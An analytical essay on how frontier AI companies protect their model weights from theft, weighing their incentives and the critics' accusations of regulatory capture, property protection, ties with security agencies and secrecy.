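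None of the 37 indicators specifically measures how well a company protects its weights. The bug bounty indicator covers flaws in how models behave, not in the machines that store them. The indicator on how companies treat risks covers containment along with several other safeguards. A company could therefore improve its grade by publishing more about its tests, even if it left its weights where any engineer could copy them. Doubling its security staff in secret would not improve its grade.

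The institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell poor practice from poor disclosure and has to assume companies' reports are truthful. Wang and colleagues had the same difficulty when they scored the White House commitments, but they scored the protection of model weights separately.

The institute's survey also asked companies how far they had implemented their safety frameworks, which is more relevant than the grades. Google said it had fully implemented everything its policy required for the risks it had detected. Anthropic and Meta chose "substantially implemented", and OpenAI said implementation was still in progress. These are the companies' own assessments, and their policies differ in strictness. Google recommends no more than SL2+ for models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks, so full implementation of its policy may provide less security than partial implementation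 of a stricter one.

SaferAI, a nonprofit whose indicators the institute uses to grade safety frameworks, publishes its own ranking of those frameworks, which assesses what companies promise rather than their actual security. In his 2024 talk, Ladish made an informed guess that most labs' security was between SL2 and SL3, with considerable variation. He had left Anthropic two years earlier and had not inspected its competitors. Google said in August 2025 that its security was in line with SL2, which is consistent with his guess.

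### Would a company pay to keep out a state?

Ladish thought companies cared about theft. Their models are valuable property, and he thought commercial incentives might be enough to get them to SL3, or in some cases SL4. He doubted that any company would reach SL5 on its own, because of the cost. He guessed that it could take about a third of an AI company's budget, but stressed that he had no precise estimate.

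Suppose two rivals each spend $3 billion a year. If one devotes a third of it to security and the other devotes 5%, the first has $2 billion left for everything else and the second has $2.85 billion, over 40% more. As in the collective-action problem that Google described, the first company would probably fall behind, and a foreign state could still steal a similar model from the second.

The obvious objection is that a developer has a lot to lose from a theft. OpenAI was worth about $300 billion when the Financial Times reported on its new rules. Suppose a theft would reduce that value by 5%, and better security would cut the annual chance of a theft from 10% to 2%. That would save OpenAI an average of $1.2 billion a year, enough to justify a very large security budget.

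But that calculation applies only to thefts that hurt the company. A criminal who publishes the weights, or a rival that sells a copy, takes away customers. An intelligence service that quietly uses the model for its own work takes away hardly any, and the company may never find out. If such a theft would cost only 0.5% of the company's value, the same improvement would save $120 million a year. The company therefore has the least financial incentive to defend against intelligence services, which are the most expensive attackers to stop.

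OpenAI's conduct fits this pattern, though two episodes are not enough to prove it. The company kept the 2023 intrusion private because it had not affected customers or partners, and it tightened its rules faster after a commercial rival appeared to have copied its models.

Timing weakens the incentive further. In June 2024 Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, told the Times that someone else getting hold of its latest technology would probably not be hugely harmful to society. That was reasonable for the models of the day, but RAND thought the missing defences for SL5 might take about five years to develop, so a company that waits until its models are dangerous enough to justify the expense will get them years too late.

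Money and strong incentives help, but some of Ladish's own examples show that a large organisation with many suppliers remains hard to defend. The US government had strong reasons to protect the F-35 fighter, whose designs he valued at more than $50 billion, yet Chinese spies stole many of the plans by first breaking into less secure suppliers. The government also lost 22 million personnel records, including the private details that people disclose to get security clearances. Nvidia and Microsoft lost source code in 2022 to Lapsus$, a loose group of young hackers who got in by tricking employees.

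Ladish therefore wanted the government and companies to share the work, because he thought technology companies had the best defenders and governments had the best attackers. Companies normally test their defences by hiring professional hackers, but these hackers are less skilled than a top intelligence service and cannot legally plant a spy on the staff or sabotage a supplier. Without a test at that level, a developer could spend a third of its budget on security and still not know whether it had reached SL5.

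He also worried about giving a government sole control of such a powerful technology, and wanted safeguards to hold that government accountable. Much of that danger would be avoided if government teams only attacked a developer's defences and reported what they found, without taking over the company or its models.

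## Why developers campaigned for stronger security

Lost sales alone cannot explain why companies warned so loudly about foreign states, because a spy who takes none of a developer's customers costs it little money. The companies themselves point to the harm a stolen model could cause. Critics suspect the companies of protecting their property, trying to influence regulation, seeking favor with security agencies or looking for a reason to keep secrets. Most of these critics were writing about AI regulation as a whole rather than the protection of model weights, and some of their points apply to lab security better than others.

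### Preventing harm

Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's security chief, told VentureBeat that the company cared much more about "non-proliferation", meaning keeping powerful technology away from people who would misuse it, than about the value of its model weights as intellectual property. A company that believed what Amodei told the Senate in 2023 would have to protect its models even if it lost nothing when they were stolen.

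The word "non-proliferation" annoyed advocates of open-source software. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, wrote in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that people associate "proliferation" with nuclear weapons, and that they call copying software "installing" or "sharing". VentureBeat reported that Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy & Technology complained about policymakers "who discuss AI weights like munitions rather than a medium".

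In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reject the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. They argue that controls on nuclear weapons are enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get, whereas AI has no such physical bottleneck and a capable state can match the best models within months. They also recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer under an arms-export law for releasing some. Courts and officials later undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

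These are objections to governments stopping people from building or publishing models. A developer that secures its own models doesn't censor anyone, so a person can reject the comparison to munitions and still want Anthropic to have strong security.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, raises an objection that applies more directly to model weights. She observes that once one developer reaches a given ability, the cost of reproducing it falls quickly. Securing the weights can therefore delay the spread of a dangerous ability but cannot prevent it. She calls the delay an "adaptation buffer", a period in which hospitals, power companies and governments can prepare.

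Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* estimates that open models trail closed ones by about six months. On that estimate, a thief who published a new model on the day its developer finished it would eliminate all six months of preparation time. If the thief published it five months later, only one month would be lost. Toner's argument therefore implies that security is most valuable when a model is new. This supports the developers' urgency, but not any hope of containing the model's capabilities permanently.

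Toner also suspects that some advocates talk about terrorists because their greater fear, of AI escaping human control, sounds "wacky", and she calls misuse a "fig leaf" for that fear. Amodei ranked his own concerns publicly in July 2026, writing on Anthropic's website that his main one was authoritarian governments building more powerful AI than the United States, and that attacks by criminals and badly aligned models came second. By that ranking, foreign intelligence services would be the most important thieves to stop, but Anthropic's ASL-3 standard left out state programmes that specifically target the company.

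### Protecting property

A simpler explanation is that weights are worth a lot of money and their owners don't want to lose them. This motive doesn't depend on any view about weapons or superintelligence, and the companies have never denied it. Clinton said only that it mattered less to Anthropic. A company could have signed the White House commitments of July 2023 for this reason or out of concern about harm, because the commitments describe unreleased weights as core intellectual property and also aim to prevent an unsanctioned release.

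The value of the weights also depends on secrecy, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell access to models that customers cannot download. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) describes all three as still depending on that business model.

### Shaping regulation

In June 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen applied an old comparison with Prohibition to calls for AI regulation. Baptists supported the ban on alcohol because they thought drinking was sinful, while bootleggers supported it because they sold illegal liquor. SiliconANGLE (2023) quotes him concluding that the Baptists are naive and the bootleggers "are cynical operators" who usually win. A month later he said that large AI companies wanted "a government-protected cartel", shielded from startups and open source by compliance rules that only big firms could afford (Confino (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the ‘big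 companies’*). His firm declined to say which companies he meant.

In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused OpenAI's Sam Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis of "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry", according to Futurism. Regulatory capture is when an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it to its own advantage. Around the same time Andrew Ng, formerly of Google Brain, said that big technology companies were exaggerating the risk of human extinction, as reported in Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023). In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Pietsch's *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025).

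Regulatory capture can happen without a conspiracy. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal paper, describes how officials who know little about a new technology seek advice from the dominant companies, which "are not disinterested". Officials are especially likely to need such advice on securing model weights, because few outsiders know how the labs store their models. Even RAND drew nearly half its interviewees from the labs.

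Security rules could also hurt small rivals, because much of the cost does not depend on a company's size. If a law required a programme costing $50 million a year, that would be 0.5% of a $10 billion budget but half of a $100 million one. A developer that publishes its weights could not comply with a duty to keep them secret.

Jack Clark called Sacks's charge "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, and the investor Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Amodei gave the most substantive reply. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025), he noted that Anthropic had proposed an early version of SB 53's exemption for companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that startups are among its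 most important customers.

The exemption addresses the complaint about startups well, but it does less to help a competitor just above the revenue threshold. In the example, the $50 million programme would take about 8% of the revenue of a company earning $600 million. SB 53 costs much less than that because it sets no minimum level of security.

Open developers have also fared better than the regulatory capture theory implies. According to Just Security, the Biden administration's diffusion rule of January 2025, which introduced export controls on model weights, covered only closed models. The burden therefore fell on the companies accused of trying to capture regulators.

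Companies may also seek influence over regulation in order to have less of it. A company that has publicly promised to protect its model weights can tell legislators that no law is necessary, as California's business lobby did when it cited voluntary commitments in opposing SB 1047. This explanation fits OpenAI and Google better than the cartel theory does, because in 2025 both asked the federal government to override state rules on frontier models.

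### Closer ties with national security agencies

If the government regards a company's weights as a national asset, it has reason to share intelligence with the company, clear its staff, buy its products and hold back its Chinese competitors. Edward Snowden suspected OpenAI of this kind of closeness to the government when it appointed Paul Nakasone. The investor Gavin Baker made a related charge against Anthropic in August 2026, describing a vision in which only the company and the US government would decide who could use very powerful AI (Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). Baker based this on a remark that people he trusted had attributed to Amodei. Anthropic's communications chief called the alleged remark "complete and utter nonsense".

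Anthropic is open about wanting to work with the agencies. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that he believed in "the existential importance of using AI to defend the United States". He also said Anthropic had been the first frontier developer on the government's classified networks. The company had won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth $200 million the previous July.

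Anthropic's support for chip controls also fits this motive. Jones (2025) noted in *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* that this support put the company at odds with Microsoft and Nvidia. But chip controls also slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors and, if Amodei is right about authoritarian governments, prevent harm. Anthropic's support is therefore consistent with at least three motives and gives little evidence for one over another.

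### A reason for secrecy

A company can cite security as a respectable reason not to answer questions. Howard feared that if only a few companies had full access to the best models, they would know more about them than anyone else, "including governments seeking to regulate or constrain them". Narayanan and Kapoor add in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that only those companies' researchers would then have the deep access that safety research needs. All three describe these problems as results of closed models, and none claims that the companies invented the threat of theft to bring them about.

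The 2023 commitments show how the excuse could work. The signatories promised to publish their tests for dangerous capabilities "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". The exception is sensible, since details of what a model knows about pathogens could help someone make one. But the company decides what is responsible to disclose, and the worst results are both the most dangerous to publish and the most embarrassing for the company.

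Staff have made a similar complaint. Leopold Aschenbrenner lost his job at OpenAI after sharing a document on safety and security with outsiders, and three former colleagues wrote in 2026 that the rules for contact with outsiders were unclear. In 2023, Clinton told VentureBeat that it was important to make researchers feel that security was helping them succeed.

Nicolas Patry, an engineer at the AI platform Hugging Face, warned against relying on secrecy at all, telling VentureBeat that anyone can inspect an open system. His point applies more to security controls than to the weights. A developer can publish the design of its controls while keeping the weights secret, much as Anthropic did when it published a design for confidential computing. The need to keep the weights secret therefore doesn't justify refusing to describe even the outline of the defences.

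### What each motive should produce

The motives lead to different expectations about conduct, and the companies' record matches each of them in part.

| Motive | What the company should then do | Conduct that fits | Conduct that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing harm | Pay for protection that customers never notice | Anthropic's limits on outgoing traffic | Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before first applying it |
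| Protecting property | Guard algorithms and data as carefully as weights | OpenAI's restrictions on who can see a project's code and data | Safety policies mostly grade the protection of weights, not of training methods |
| Shaping regulation | Support the rules that rivals would find hardest | Anthropic sought compulsory testing, which it already underwent | Anthropic supported an exemption for smaller companies |
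| Ties with security agencies | Change its language with the administration | Anthropic stressed espionage and American leadership in 2025 | Anthropic openly defied the administration in 2026 |
| Secrecy | Withhold facts that would be useless to a thief | Most companies do not even confirm that they watch for insider threats | Anthropic backed a law requiring disclosure |

Some of these tests are weaker than they look. A company that cares only about its property will also pay for protection its customers never see. A company concerned about harm should spend more on protection than it is likely to lose itself, though outsiders don't know what the companies spend. It should also base protection on how dangerous a model is rather than on how much it earns, as the written safety policies do. But a developer's most dangerous model is usually also its most valuable, so either motive would have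 led Anthropic to put stronger protection around Claude Opus 4.

A cheap model that was good at designing pathogens and sold badly would make a clean test. No developer has announced such a case.

How a company protects its algorithms is better evidence of its motives. A terrorist could do little with a stolen training method, because using it takes a data centre, but a rival company could put it to use. OpenAI said publicly in 2023 that it kept its source code under control, along with its weights, and it sped up its security work after DeepSeek released a competing model. That looks more like worry about competitors than about terrorists. However, a company that feared hostile states would also guard its algorithms, because those states have data centres too.

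Anthropic's motive for requesting compulsory testing is similarly unclear. Jones remarked that the rule would change little for the company, which had already let the US and British governments test a model. A firm trying to burden its rivals would ask for rules it already met, but so would a firm that believed in testing, since it would have started before the law required it.

### Open models as a test case

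A better test of the capture theory than usual came in July 2026. Kimi K3, a Chinese open model, had nearly matched the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and the Trump administration was considering action against open models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led an open letter urging Washington not to restrict them. A ban would have removed a cheap competitor to every company that sells access to closed models.

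OpenAI and Google did not sign at first but later did, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Their signatures are evidence against the idea that they wanted regulation to eliminate open rivals, although refusing to sign would have been unpopular in the industry by then.

Anthropic did not sign, and critics including Sacks accused it of using safety to defend its business. Amodei replied that the company had never advocated a ban. He conceded that a ban "would protect US AI companies from competition, but that has never been my goal", and argued that it would not stop criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Anthropic declined to support the measure that would have hurt its open rivals most.

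The measures Amodei did support still affect open models. He wanted mandatory testing for every sufficiently capable model, and wrote that open models are very hard to monitor and that developers cannot withdraw them after release. A strict test could therefore be much harder for an open model to pass. The Astral Codex Ten essay says that the few people who propose policies incompatible with open models describe the effect as collateral damage, not as something they want. That may be accurate, but such policies could still stop a developer from publishing its work.

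Defenders of open models also have commercial interests. Andreessen's firm invests in startups, and he sat on Meta's board when he warned of a cartel, as Confino noted. Platformer found that the policy proposals Mark Zuckerberg published in August 2026 "map neatly to Meta's commercial interests". Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models.

### Changes of language and their limits

Anthropic's public language did change with the administration. In his October 2025 statement, Amodei quoted Vice President Vance with approval, praised the president's AI plan and listed the company's federal contracts. But while Biden was president, both Amodei and Altman had already called for staying ahead of authoritarian rivals, so the change was mostly in emphasis.

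It also had limits. In the same conciliatory statement, Amodei defended Anthropic's opposition to a ten-year ban on state AI laws and criticised chip sales to China. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on using its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the administration blacklisted the company. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei responded that Anthropic's staff were "patriotic Americans" who had drawn their red lines to defend American values. If Anthropic had mainly wanted to be close to the security agencies, it would probably have given way.

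On 12 June the Commerce Department used export control law to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its two most powerful models (Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Critics accused Anthropic of helping to bring the order on itself with its warnings about AI. A Financial Times analysis, carried in Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026), found that about five in every thousand words Anthropic and Amodei published that year concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI and Altman.

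The episode is some evidence against the view that Anthropic warned about danger purely for profit, since the company lost customers as a result, if only for a few weeks. It is weaker evidence about the company's motives in 2023, because Anthropic could hardly have foreseen the order, and a selfish strategy could also have backfired.

Anthropic also appeared to sacrifice revenue by refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control. In his February 2026 statement, Amodei put the lost revenue at several hundred million dollars. The refusal is consistent with concern about harm and with a national security motive. It is also consistent with a wish to protect its property, because a Chinese-owned customer might use its access to distil Claude.

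### Does self-interest make the argument wrong?

Sacks could be right about Anthropic's strategy and the weights could still be badly protected, because an intruder's ability to copy them does not depend on who profits from the warning. Kahn made a similar point about regulation in his reply to Sacks. He argued that large restaurant chains probably find food safety rules easier to follow than small restaurants do, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants and the public is better off with the rules.

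Self-interest affects how much a warning proves. Suppose an observer thinks a threat is as likely to be serious as not. An expert with nothing to gain would warn of it 90% of the time if it were serious and 10% if it weren't, so the expert's warning should raise the observer's estimate from 50% to 90%. A company that gains from alarm might give the same warning 90% of the time if the threat were serious and 80% if it weren't, so its warning should raise the estimate only to about 53%.

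A warning from a developer that stands to gain from it is therefore nearly worthless as evidence, but the developer's interest doesn't make the threat less likely. Observers have to look for evidence that doesn't come from the company, and some of the developers' claims can be checked this way. Court records establish that Linwei Ding took thousands of pages from Google, whatever Google's motives for talking about security. Anthropic's early findings on biological weapons were much harder to check because the company kept the details for private briefings, so its interest is a good reason for caution about them.

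### Can a company believe in a policy that benefits it?

A company can sincerely believe in a policy and also profit from it, though Andreessen's comparison assigns sincerity and profit to different people, the Baptists and the bootleggers. People who thought advanced AI was dangerous founded Anthropic and later built a business selling closed models. Strong security makes commercial sense for that business, but this did not make their belief false or insincere.

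*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against centralised AI regulation, notes that the process of regulatory capture "need not be a corrupt one". An executive may honestly find the evidence for a rule more persuasive when the rule is convenient. Anthropic's letters on SB 1047 could be an example. The company by all appearances sincerely supported strong security, and it also concluded that the state should seldom be able to enforce it before a theft.

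Developers' conduct is the best evidence of their motives when belief and commercial advantage would lead them to act differently. Anthropic's break with the Pentagon cost it government business that a purely commercial company would have tried to keep. In May 2025, however, Anthropic narrowed the insider-threat standard it had promised to meet, just before releasing a valuable product. OpenAI did not tell the FBI about its 2023 intrusion, when doing so might have helped other targets but would have brought the company no obvious benefit.
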